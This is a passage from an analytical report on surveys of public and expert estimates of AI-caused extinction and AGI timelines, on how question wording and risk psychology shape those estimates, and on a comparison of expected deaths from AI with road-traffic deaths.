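| "Future AI advances" causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| The same outcome, caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| "Future AI advances" causing it "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| "Extremely bad" outcomes, such as human extinction, as a share of 100% | 2,704 | 9% | 5% |

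The answers about loss of control are too high to be consistent with the others. Extinction from losing control of AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so it can't be more probable than all kinds combined. Yet its median was twice as high, as it had been in 2022, and chance would seldom produce a three-point gap between the means of groups this large. Naming a specific cause may have made extinction easier to picture. Some researchers may also have read the question as asking how likely extinction is if we can't control these systems, which would justify a higher answer.

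Adding "within the next 100 years" to the question left the median at 5 percent and lowered the mean by less than two points. The researchers surveyed may have expected nearly all of the danger to come within that period, which would fit their combined forecast of a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. Or they may have paid little attention to the time limit. We can't tell from the survey which explanation is right, so the 5 percent may not be a reliable forecast for a particular period.

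The general question produced the lowest mean. On its face, it should have produced the highest, because it assumed that very powerful AI would exist, and "extremely bad" could cover more than extinction and disempowerment. But a researcher who put 60 percent on disaster had only 40 percent left for all the other outcomes, which may have curbed the most extreme answers. The median, which doesn't depend on how extreme those answers are, was again 5 percent.

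Critics of the survey have mostly attacked its response rate. Only 15 percent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, and those who worry about AI may be more willing to respond. Grace and colleagues reply that 15 percent is normal for a large survey of experts. They cite an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26 percent, and say the expected rate with more than 20,000 invitations is about 10 percent. This is a decent defence of how AI Impacts ran the survey, but the views of the other 85 percent are still unknown. If they are less worried, the true figures are lower than the survey's.

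The other objection is about framing, and Grace and colleagues raise it themselves. They cite how far the graduates' estimates fell when the question asked for odds instead of percentages, and concede that something similar "might apply at some scale" to AI researchers. They say that expertise and training in mathematics could protect the researchers. They also note that participants who had thought more about risks from AI tended to give higher numbers, which suggests that examples of rare events wouldn't make them lower their estimates sharply. That argument is rather weak, because people who already find AI frightening are likely to spend more time thinking about its risks, and the correlation may show only that. A thousandfold drop, which would be mild compared with the graduates', would turn the researchers' 5 percent into 1 in 20,000. When Karger gave his interview, the Institute hadn't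 yet tried the odds version on experts or superforecasters.

The tournament provides better evidence that specialists will give probabilities outside the range of 1 to 99 percent. It also asked about extinction by 2100 from causes outside human control, such as asteroids. The experts put the chance at 0.004 percent, or 1 in 25,000, and the superforecasters gave virtually the same answer. So both groups can give very small probabilities when past events offer some guide. There is no such guide for extinction by AI, and the wording of the question may affect their answers as much as anyone else's.

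### Reading the numbers anyway

The answers can still indicate roughly how much of the danger to humanity the graduates attributed to AI. Their estimates fell by a factor of more than half a million with odds instead of percentages, but the median for AI remained a similar share of the median for all causes: two-fifths in percentages and half in odds.

How people rank dangers can also depend on how the question is asked. When the graduates answered in percentages, their median was 2 percent by 2100 for both extinction by AI and extinction by nuclear war. When Rethink Priorities asked people in April 2023 to choose the most likely cause of extinction from a list, 42 percent picked nuclear war and 4 percent picked AI. People who think in whole percentages have few numbers to choose from below 5, so they can easily give the same number to two dangers they would rank far apart. A list is better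 for finding out which danger people think is most likely, though it can't show how probable they think any of them is.

Repeating a question word for word may not be enough to establish a trend. Between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT made AI front-page news, AI researchers' median probability of extinction from "future AI advances" stayed at 5 percent and the mean barely changed. But the mean probability they gave to "extremely bad" outcomes fell from 14 to 9 percent, so whether researchers seem to have become noticeably calmer depends on which question is used. The 2023 survey also drew on six publication venues, up from two in 2022, though Grace and colleagues found no sign that this affected opinions much.

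Comparisons between groups that answered in the same format are probably the most informative. The tournament's AI experts put the probability of extinction by AI at 3 percent, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38 percent. This can't be because the experts give higher numbers for everything, since the two groups agreed almost exactly on risks such as asteroids. They disagree about AI, though it remains unclear whether these figures accurately describe how much.

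## How soon do people expect it to happen?

Many Americans expect AI to match skilled people within a few years, but far fewer think it is likely to wipe out humanity within ten years. The two views are compatible, but they come mostly from separate polls, so working out whether the same people hold both takes some care.

### When the technology arrives

The earliest dates come from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes to digital minds, has run since 2021. In a 2023 supplement, the median respondent expected AGI in two years, and both human-level AI and superintelligence in five. The Institute didn't define these terms because it wanted to know what people already took them to mean. It ran the survey again in late 2024 and, according to Pauketat's *2025 End of Year Summary* (2026), in 2025.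 Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, still describe the public as expecting all three within two to five years. The 2023 respondents' date for AGI has now passed, but whether they were wrong depends on how AGI is defined.

*High-level machine intelligence*, from the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gives an older result from the 2018 survey that also asked about global risks. The survey asked 2,000 Americans about high-level machine intelligence, which it defined as machines able to do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today" better than the median human. The median respondent put the chance of this at 54 percent by 2028, 70 percent by 2038 and 88 percent by 2068. GovAI then fitted a curve to each person's three answers, and the average of these curves reached 50 percent in 2026. Answers varied widely, with the middle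 half of respondents giving 30 to 70 percent for 2028.

Public First, the firm behind Politico's poll, has asked when an AI "as smart as a human" is likely to appear. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports that 55 percent of Americans expected one by the end of the 2030s, compared with 56 percent a year earlier. Twenty-eight percent thought one already existed, and about half expected an AI at least ten times as intelligent as a human by some point in the 2040s.

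The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, reports the results of Bryson Gillette's timing question in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Forty-nine percent expected expert-level AI within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five. Those totals presumably include people who ticked "already exists".

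### When disaster strikes

Pollsters haven't usually asked for the year of a catastrophe. They name a period and ask how likely extinction is within it.

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 9 percent of American adults thought extinction by AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22 percent within fifty. A YouGov poll the same month set no time limit, and 44 percent of respondents said it was somewhat or very likely that AI would end humanity. The lack of a time limit may explain part of the difference, although "somewhat likely" is also easier to agree with than "moderately likely".

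People might hide a belief that could make them look irrational, so Rethink Priorities asked respondents to guess what percentage of other Americans thought extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13 percent and the mean was 18 percent. That could mean some people were too embarrassed to admit the belief, or just that they overestimated how alarmed others were. Even if 18 percent were correct, a large majority would not expect extinction within ten years.

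In the same poll, 67 percent thought it at least moderately likely that AI would eventually become more intelligent than people. So at least 45 percent thought this but did not think extinction within fifty years was even moderately likely. Similarly, in GovAI's 2018 survey, the typical respondent thought high-level machine intelligence was more likely than not within ten years, but only 12 percent expected its long-run effect to be "extremely bad", with human extinction as a possible result.

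Public First found that 22 percent of respondents thought there was more than a 10 percent chance that a superintelligence would cause human extinction within a hundred years. About 30 percent said the same of climate change, and about 17 percent of an asteroid.

In an April 2023 YouGov poll, 18 percent of Americans said the end of humanity from any cause was at least somewhat likely within ten years, and 16 percent weren't sure. For a thousand years, those figures were 51 percent and 19 percent. Adults under 30 were more than twice as likely as people 65 and over to expect the end within ten years (30 percent compared with 13), but the gap narrowed over longer periods. This difference explains only part of young people's greater fear of extinction, because the age gap in concern was even wider.

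### What specialists expect now

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives dates for AGI from a panel surveyed in April and May 2026. Under its demanding definition of AGI, a commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

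The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that before 2100 most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance of it happening by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance of agreement before 2100 and, if it happens, a 50 percent chance of it happening by 2047.

News stories can easily leave out the "if". Someone with exactly the median expert's views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40 percent (0.8 × 0.5), and that chance wouldn't reach 50 percent until the later 2050s.

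Forecasters who follow AI closely tend to give earlier dates. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, people who took its 2025 survey gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. Their forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmark scores, too low on AI companies' revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Sentinel, a forecasting group, gives a range of 2028 to 2050 for superintelligence, with a median of 2039, assuming no catastrophe and no deliberate slowdown.

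*AI 2040* and similar scenarios that give dates come from forecasters who have their own models. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes one model, built around the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The latest revision made the dates slightly earlier.

### Early for AGI, late for a day's work

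The public often expects AGI sooner than specialists do, but in one survey it expected a specific milestone later. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2037 for the public, 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters.

The early dates and the late one come from different polls, and the Institute's post gives no AGI date for the public, so it isn't clear that many people expect AI to match skilled experts across a wide range of work in 2027 but not to do a day's programming until 2037. Those two expectations would be inconsistent, unless someone has an unusual idea of expertise, because an AI that matched skilled experts should be able to do a day's programming.

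Loose definitions probably explain much of the difference between people's forecasts. AIMS respondents were given no definitions. Dupont and colleagues found that over 40 percent of Americans thought an AI would need to feel emotions to be as smart as a human, and 28 percent thought human-level AI already existed. People with such different ideas are unlikely to be forecasting the same event.

GovAI rejected this explanation for its 2018 result because the gap between the public and AI researchers, who had answered a stricter question, seemed too large to be explained this way. GovAI also says an earlier pilot using the researchers' definition gave similar results (medians of 44 percent by 2027 and 62 percent by 2037). However, the definition it quotes from the pilot requires only "the intelligence of an average human being", while the researchers' definition required machines to do every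 task better and more cheaply than human workers. The pilot therefore doesn't show how the public would have answered under the researchers' definition.

In a study by Toby Walsh, which GovAI cites, the median AI expert gave high-level machine intelligence a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2061, and the median non-expert gave it the same chance by 2039. The non-experts were readers of a news article about AI, though, and such readers may expect more of the technology than most people do.

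Vague wording is also unlikely to explain the Future of Life Institute's result. Respondents read a description of expert-level AI with seven examples, including running original research projects and diagnosing patients as well as specialist doctors do, and half still expected it within two years. But they also read that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were working on it and, in the description of superhuman AI, that many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Counting "already exists", four of the six dated answers on Bryson Gillette's form fell within the next ten years, so someone who had no idea and picked an answer near the middle would have seemed to expect AI fairly soon.

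The polls also reached different people. Pauketat and colleagues put the AIMS questions to 1,099 Americans recruited through Ipsos and other panels and to 1,510 recruited on Prolific, and the two groups' answers differed significantly on 82 percent of the items. Prolific users were much more likely to have had a conversation with a robot or AI (64 percent compared with 29) and less likely to think that sentient AI already exists (11 percent compared with 17). They also saw AI as less of a threat. Differences in age, politics and experience of AI didn't reliably account for the gap, so weighting a Prolific sample to match the census may not remove it. Rethink Priorities used a weighted Prolific sample, so its figures of 9 and 22 percent could be somewhat low.

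Specialists' estimates also vary by region. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that AI researchers from Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task in 30 years, while those from North America expected it in 74 years. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave a date only 11 years earlier than the rest.

But samples and definitions leave something unexplained within the Forecasting Research Institute's own results. All three groups also forecast the longest tasks on which AI would reach 80 percent success by the end of 2026. They nearly agreed: 3 hours for the public, 3.4 for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. So the public expected the figure to double in about eight months. At that pace it would pass eight hours around the end of 2027, a decade before the public's median date.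 (A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey had even closed.)

Perhaps many people expect progress to stall, or don't realise how quickly repeated doubling adds up. Experts' answers also imply some slowing, though much less. The public panel also expected AI to matter less by 2040 than experts did, which suggests people who name an early date for "human-level AI" may be imagining something fairly modest.

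### Dates that move with the wording

AI researchers' forecasts are even less consistent. Grace and colleagues asked one group when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked another group the same about every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50 percent chance of this by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. The gap of 69 years is smaller than the 104-year gap in 2022, when the dates were 2060 and 2164, but all three of AI Impacts' surveys have found a gap of this kind.

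Grace and colleagues don't know the cause. Only the researchers asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The others first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. They may have thought more about physical work, or about when employers would adopt the machines, even though the question told them to consider only what was feasible.

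The effect of thinking about particular jobs is an appealing explanation because it would also fit the public's answers. A surgeon's job or an eight-hour programming job brings to mind several obstacles that the phrase "human-level AI" does not. By contrast, naming a specific cause of extinction seemed to raise researchers' estimates of its likelihood, perhaps because a cause suggests how something could happen rather than what could get in the way.

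Grace and colleagues also asked for the same forecast in two formats. Half of the researchers gave the probability that machines would master every task within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10, 50 and 90 percent. The 50 percent point was 34 years away in the first format and 17 years away in the second. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so AI Impacts gave them equal weight when it calculated the 2047 date.

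Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman's work on psychological distance offers a more general explanation of why details matter. They argue that people think about distant events abstractly, focusing on what they mean and why they matter, and about near events concretely, focusing on how they would happen. A person who considers AGI only in the abstract could easily overlook the practical difficulties. But this can't be the full explanation, since much of the public expects AGI within a few years, and an event that near should make people think about the details.

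The theory seems more useful for explaining feelings. Rethink Priorities found that people's everyday worry about AI was more closely related to whether they expected net harm from it than to whether they expected extinction. It suggests that harms such as job losses may be easier to picture than extinction.

### Converting one forecast window into another

Forecasts for different periods can be compared if the annual risk stays the same. Call that risk h. The chance of getting through one year without a catastrophe is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through T years is (1 − h) multiplied by itself T times. The probability of a catastrophe within T years is therefore

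P = 1 − (1 − h)^T

Suppose someone puts the risk at 10 percent over the next ten years. Solving the formula for the annual risk gives h = 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05 percent. If that rate continues, the probability over fifty years is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 percent. Multiplying 10 percent by five would give 50 percent, which is too high because it counts later catastrophes even in futures where one has already happened.

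The median American in Rethink Priorities' June 2023 poll put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 15 percent. Spread evenly over 77 years, that is about 2 percent a decade, or 10 percent over fifty years. So a person could believe the 15 percent estimate and still consider extinction within ten years very unlikely.

If humanity had a constant 0.7 percent risk of ending each decade, the chance of it ending within a thousand years would be about 50 percent. Roughly 30 percent of Americans told YouGov that humanity was unlikely to end in that time. They must have thought the risk was lower, expected it to fall, or, most likely, not done the calculation.

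A constant rate is reasonable for asteroids, which are no more likely to hit Earth this century than last. It is much less suitable for AI. The risk of losing control of superhuman AI is close to zero while no such system exists, may rise steeply when one does, and could fall again if people learn to control it. The formula then needs a separate risk for each year:

P = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_T)

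A person might expect no risk for ten years, 2 percent a year for the next ten, and 0.1 percent a year after that. Her probabilities would then be zero over ten years, 18 percent over twenty and 21 percent over fifty. Anyone who projected from her ten-year answer would conclude that she saw no danger, and projecting from her twenty-year answer would put her fifty-year figure at about 40 percent.

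Extrapolating from a short period to a longer one at a constant rate can also overstate the risk a person expects if she is unsure of the rate. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that AI carries a 2 percent risk of catastrophe each year and that it carries none. She should put the probability of catastrophe at about 9 percent over ten years and 32 percent over fifty, but extrapolating from the ten-year figure would give 38 percent over fifty. Her estimate can never exceed 50 percent, however long the period, because she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the danger doesn't exist. Each decade without a catastrophe should also make her somewhat more confident that there is no danger.

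### Do people notice the window?

Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and colleagues, who ran large forecasting tournaments on world events, found that ordinary forecasters often gave nearly the same probability when an event had twice as long to happen. Superforecasters adjusted their answers more. People who ignore the time frame are presumably judging only how likely the event feels.

GovAI's 2018 survey allows a rough test of how people adjust their forecasts about AI for longer periods. The median estimates of the chance of high-level machine intelligence were 54 percent within ten years, 70 percent within twenty and 88 percent within fifty. People gave higher chances for longer periods, but a constant rate would have raised the last two figures to 79 and 98 percent. If it hadn't arrived in the first decade, the medians imply a 35 percent chance in the second, and about 26 percent in each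 later decade if it still hadn't arrived.

That pattern could be a mistake or it could be sensible. If machines haven't reached human level after ten years of heavy investment, the problem is probably harder than it looked, and a lower chance in the next decade is reasonable. The same respondents also answered for all three periods, which draws attention to the differences between the periods, so people who saw only one might well have adjusted less.

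To tell whether people overlook the time frame in a question or believe the danger will come early, pollsters could randomly assign each person one time frame and then ask in which years the danger would be greatest. Similar answers for twenty and fifty years would make sense among people who name the 2030s, but not among those who expect about the same danger every year.

### Always twenty years away?

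Sceptics sometimes joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, traces a version of this claim to Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's 2015 analysis of historical predictions. That analysis found that forecasters tended to place AGI roughly 15 to 25 years in the future, whenever they made the forecast. The review cautions that the finding comes from a limited dataset.

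If the pattern held today, it would be a serious reason to distrust the dates, because a predicted date that is always twenty years away gives almost no information about when the event will happen. Twenty years is also a convenient distance for forecasters, since it is near enough to interest an audience but too far off for anyone to check the forecast soon.

The surveys above, together with one more, allow a partial test. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes a survey of experts whose results were already circulating by 2014.

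| When asked | Who | Forecast of | Middle date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2014 | Experts, Müller and Bostrom | High-level machine intelligence | 2040–2050 | 26–36 or more |
| 2016 | AI researchers, AI Impacts | Machines better at every task | 2061 | 45 |
| 2018 | US public, Center for the Governance of AI | High-level machine intelligence | 2026 | 8 |
| 2022 | AI researchers, AI Impacts | Machines better at every task | 2060 | 38 |
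| 2023 | AI researchers, Grace and colleagues | Machines better at every task | 2047 | 24 |
| 2023 | US public, AIMS | AGI, undefined | 2025 | 2 |
| 2025 | Survey takers, AI Futures Project | AI better at every cognitive task | 2030 | 5 |
| 2025 | US public, Future of Life Institute | Expert-level AI | About 2027 | 2 |
| 2026 | Forecasters, Sentinel | Superintelligence | 2039 | 13 |
| 2026 | Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 | 24 |
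| 2026 | Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 | 21 |

Only three of the eleven fall between 15 and 25 years. This doesn't refute Armstrong and Sotala, who looked at individual predictions, because a group's median can lie outside the range where many of its members' predictions cluster. People who publish predictions may also differ from those who answer surveys, since someone who expects AGI in two hundred years has little reason to write an article about it but can still give that answer in a survey.

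AI Impacts' surveys provide the best check on whether researchers habitually give a date the same number of years away, because the question stayed the same. Between 2016 and 2022, the median date moved one year earlier, whereas habit alone would have moved it six years later. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, it moved another thirteen years earlier, which habit wouldn't explain either.

Expert panels in 2023 and 2026 both put AGI 24 years away, which suggests that the expected date moves back as time passes, but the panels were different and used different definitions of AGI. The public's expected date may be moving back too. It was eight years away in 2018 and two years away in both 2023 and 2025, though these surveys also asked different questions. Public First asked the same question in 2023 and 2024, and the share of Americans who expected human-level AI by the end of the 2030s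 barely changed. That fits a fixed date slightly better than one that moves back, but a single year is too short to tell.

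## How does a small chance of catastrophe compare with everyday dangers?

Someone who thinks AI has a 2 percent chance of ending humanity by 2100 still has to decide how much that risk matters compared with everyday dangers such as heart disease and road accidents. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes two ways to judge a risk. People can combine how likely each bad outcome is with how bad it would be, or they can go by how threatening the risk feels, which psychologists measure with rating scales. These two methods can rank the same dangers very differently.

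### Misjudging what kills people

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) tested how well Americans knew how common different causes of death were. They showed pairs of causes to 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and asked which was more likely and by how many times. People usually chose correctly when one cause was at least twice as common as the other. They were much worse at estimating the ratio, and some of their choices were badly wrong. For example, four-fifths of the students thought accidents killed more people than strokes, although strokes killed 85 percent more.

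In another experiment, the researchers told students that car accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and asked them to estimate the deaths from forty other causes. The table gives some typical answers as geometric means, which limit the effect of a few enormous guesses.

| Cause of death | Typical estimate | Actual deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 379 | 2 |
| Tornado | 688 | 90 |
| Diabetes | 2,138 | 38,950 |
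| Homicide | 8,441 | 18,860 |
| Stroke | 10,668 | 209,100 |
| Heart disease | 25,900 | 738,000 |

The students' estimates varied far less than the true death counts. Heart disease killed 369,000 times as many people as botulism, but their estimates for the two differed by only a factor of 68. They guessed less than half the true number of homicide deaths, though homicide often appears on lists of overestimated dangers. They overestimated it only relative to other causes that were about as common. If people understate differences this much for deaths that officials count every year, they may well give similar numbers for a one-in-a-thousand and a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction.

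Trouble with large numbers doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. When Lichtenstein and colleagues asked students how many times as common one English word was as another, their answers tracked the true ratios, even when these ran into the thousands. People see many words every day but very few deaths. The first number people read also affected their estimates of deaths. A group given 1,000 deaths by electrocution as a starting point gave lower estimates for most causes, including 88 instead of 379 for botulism. This is a much smaller example of the kind of anchoring that may have shifted the public's answers about extinction.

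In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) tested whether people overestimate dramatic deaths because the news is full of them, which many textbooks also conclude from this study. He compared the study with two later ones, from Germany and Switzerland. In all three countries, the media covered dramatic causes of death far more than their death tolls warranted, but only the Americans of the 1970s overestimated those causes compared with undramatic ones. Across the three studies, the best predictor of people's estimates was how many cases they could recall among their own family, friends and acquaintances.

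Pachur had few studies to work with (the German one had 45 participants), and he compared the order in which people ranked the causes, which can miss errors in how large people think each risk is. He also points out that the media could still affect how risky something *feels*. Even so, his result suggests that someone might read about AI takeovers for years and still think the danger remote because nobody they know has died in one.

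### Dread

When people call something risky, they mean more than how often it kills. Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) reports that members of the League of Women Voters and students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of thirty activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth and put cars first. The experts' ranking largely followed how many deaths each one caused per year.

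Slovic and his colleagues had people rate many hazards on a long list of qualities, and found that the ratings mostly reflected two dimensions. One is dread, which is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, fatal and able to kill many people at once. The other is unfamiliarity, which is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science and slow to show their effects. Dread better predicted how risky lay people thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. Driving is familiar, and it produces little dread because the driver has control and a crash rarely kills more than a few people.

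*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) applies Slovic's approach to AI, comparing how the public and academic AI experts rate its risks, benefits and overall value. These ratings don't show where AI falls on Slovic's two dimensions, but his criteria give a fair idea. An AI that escaped human control and killed everyone would score about as high on dread as anything can, and high on unfamiliarity too. A chatbot that helps with emails is familiar, and the user can easily stop using it. "AI" therefore covers things near opposite corners of Slovic's map, and when a poll question refers only to "AI", each respondent has to choose which to consider. The eight in ten Americans who told AP-NORC that the government must keep AI under human control were responding to the possible lack of control, which is central to dread.

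*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* also describes a pattern that researchers have found for many technologies, including gene technology and nuclear energy. People see technologies they consider useful as safer, and those they consider risky as less useful. This could be a poor way to judge AI. A system that can run a laboratory without supervision might find cures for diseases but also design new ones, so the benefit and the danger could increase together.

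### When the probability drops out

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, argued in *Probability Neglect* (2002) that when an outcome arouses strong emotion, people focus on how bad it would be and hardly consider how likely it is. His main evidence included an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. Participants would typically pay 7 dollars to avoid a 1 percent chance of an electric shock and only 10 dollars to avoid a 99 percent chance. By contrast, they would pay 1 dollar to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing 20 dollars and 18 dollars to avoid a 99 percent chance.

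If people respond to extinction as they do to the shock, those who put its chance at 2 percent and those who put it at 0.002 percent could report much the same concern. Someone who feels nothing when she hears "AI catastrophe" may just as easily make the opposite error and treat the chance as zero, which also neglects the probability.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer tried to count the deaths this sort of fear can cause. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans stopped flying and some drove instead, though driving is much more dangerous per mile. In 2004 he estimated that the switch had caused about 350 extra road deaths by the end of 2001, more than the number of passengers who died on the four hijacked planes. In 2006 he put the toll over twelve months at about 1,500. The economists Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon later controlled for weather and other influences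 on road deaths, and estimated as many as 2,300 extra deaths.

Jenny Su and colleagues (2009) disputed the explanation. They found no clear national increase, but in the Northeast, near the attacks, fatal crashes and signs of drink or drugs among drivers both rose, which they suspected was due to stress. Travellers also had ordinary reasons to avoid airports that autumn, such as long security queues. All these totals depend on an estimate of how many people would have died on the roads without the attacks, so the figure of 1,500 is much less certain than it appears in popular retellings.

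Even if Gigerenzer was right, his example has limited use for AI. He could call the fear of flying excessive because planes and cars both have known death rates. Nobody has a comparable rate for superintelligence, so we can't say whether dread leads people to overestimate the danger or just stops them from ignoring it.

### What 1 percent weighs

Psychologists have tried to measure how much influence small probabilities have on choices. In prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between risky options, a person doesn't multiply each outcome by its probability p. She multiplies it by a decision weight, which Tversky and Kahneman gave in 1992 as

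w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The number γ sets how far the weights depart from the probabilities. If γ is 1, then w(p) = p. For losses, Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at 0.69. With p = 0.01, the top of the fraction is 0.0417 and the bottom is 1.051, so the weight is about 0.04. A 1 percent chance of a loss therefore counts like a 4 percent chance, while a 50 percent chance counts like 45 percent. A person can know that the chance is 1 percent and still pay about four times as much to be rid of it as the odds alone would justify.

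The weights also shrink the differences between small chances. The tournament's graduates put extinction by AI at 2 percent in one format and 1 in 30 million in another, a factor of 600,000. The formula turns these into weights of about 6 percent and 1 in 144,000, which differ by a factor of 9,000. (Tversky and Kahneman fitted the curve to gambles with chances between 1 and 99 percent, so extending it to 1 in 30 million is only arithmetic. They had also warned that people may either exaggerate very small chances or ignore them completely.)

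People in such experiments read the odds on a page. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues (2004) had some participants read a description of each gamble and others learn about it by drawing outcomes one at a time, as often as they liked. Those who read the description chose as though they overweighted rare outcomes, while those who drew outcomes chose as though they underweighted them. Part of the reason is that people who draw only a few times may never see a rare outcome. If a gamble has a 10 percent chance of a loss, someone who draws from it seven times has a 48 percent chance of never seeing the loss (0.9^7).

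Nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe, and nobody would survive extinction to learn from it. A person who judges AI by experience may have used it thousands of times without disaster, and Hertwig's result predicts that she will neglect the danger. But if a pollster describes the danger to her, she is judging from a description instead and may give it too much weight. This difference may be one reason voters who call extinction likely can leave AI off their list of top issues.

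### AI among everyday fears

Chapman University's annual Survey of American Fears puts AI and everyday dangers on one list. KPQ's *America’s Top Fears Just Changed* (2026) reports that 51.9 percent of Americans in 2026 were afraid of AI harming the political process, and 51.8 percent were afraid of someone they love becoming seriously ill. Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek article on the survey, reports that NORC questioned 1,221 adults online in April. Popular Science notes that, with a margin of error of 3.79 points, the order of the third to tenth fears is uncertain.

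This result doesn't show that Americans consider an AI catastrophe as serious a threat as illness in the family. The item was about politics, and a person can fear fake campaign videos without ever having thought about extinction. Fear also isn't an estimate of risk. More people feared another world war (58 percent) than a loved one falling seriously ill, even though the war may never happen and nearly everyone will see someone they love become seriously ill.

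Chapman's list ranks dangers by how many Americans fear them, and corrupt government officials come first (61.1 percent), as in most years. In Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most*, David Brancaccio compares the list to triage and suggests that anyone who wants to improve the world treat it as a set of priorities. But triage ranks patients by how badly hurt they are, and the list doesn't measure how much harm each danger does.

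AI's entry into the top ten also depends on which questions Chapman asked. Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) already included AI replacing people at work, which 49.2 percent feared, although Popular Science calls 2026 the first year with questions about AI. In 2026, nearly the same share, 49.7 percent, feared a different item, AI harming the economy, which ranked seventh. Fear of biological warfare fell from 52.3 to 48.2 percent, below both of AI's top-ten entries. AI may have climbed the list partly because people became less afraid of other things.

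The survey offers a small test of the idea that experience leads people to neglect risks. Among people who use AI at least once a week, 46 percent feared its effect on politics, compared with 55 percent of those who never use it. Hertwig's result would predict a difference in this direction, but people who were already relaxed about AI are probably also quicker to start using it.

### Counting expected deaths

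One way to compare these dangers is by expected deaths, which are the number of deaths an event would cause multiplied by its probability. With 8.2 billion people in the world, a 2 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100 means 164 million expected deaths. Road accidents kill about 1.19 million people a year, according to the World Health Organization, or roughly 88 million over the 74 years to 2100 if the rate stays the same. By this measure, the danger from AI is almost twice that from traffic.

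A probability a million times smaller would mean 164 expected deaths, as many people as die on the roads in a little over an hour. So the comparison depends almost entirely on the probability, and estimates vary a great deal. Growiec and Prettner (2026) report another estimate in *The Economics of p(doom)*. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 percent, with about 3 points of that from AI. The table applies the same calculation to that figure and to the tournament's. Each yearly risk is the probability spread evenly over 74 years.

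| Who estimated extinction by AI before 2100 | Probability | Expected deaths | Same number of road deaths takes | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament's AI experts | 3% | 246 million | 207 years | 1 in 2,400 |
| Metaculus users | About 3% | 246 million | 207 years | 1 in 2,400 |
| Graduates, asked for a percentage | 2% | 164 million | 138 years | 1 in 3,700 |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 31 million | 26 years | 1 in 19,000 |
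| Graduates, asked for odds | 1 in 30 million | 273 | 2 hours | 1 in 2.2 billion |

The two dangers have equal expected deaths when the probability of extinction is 88 million divided by 8.2 billion, or about 1.07 percent. This break-even probability is more useful than any single estimate, because a person who can't say whether the chance is 2 or 10 percent can still tell that both are above it. But the experts' estimates are above it and the superforecasters' are below it, so this crude comparison depends on which group she trusts. If she overweights small chances of loss, as prospect theory describes, and the road deaths are almost certain, her break-even falls to about 0.14 percent.

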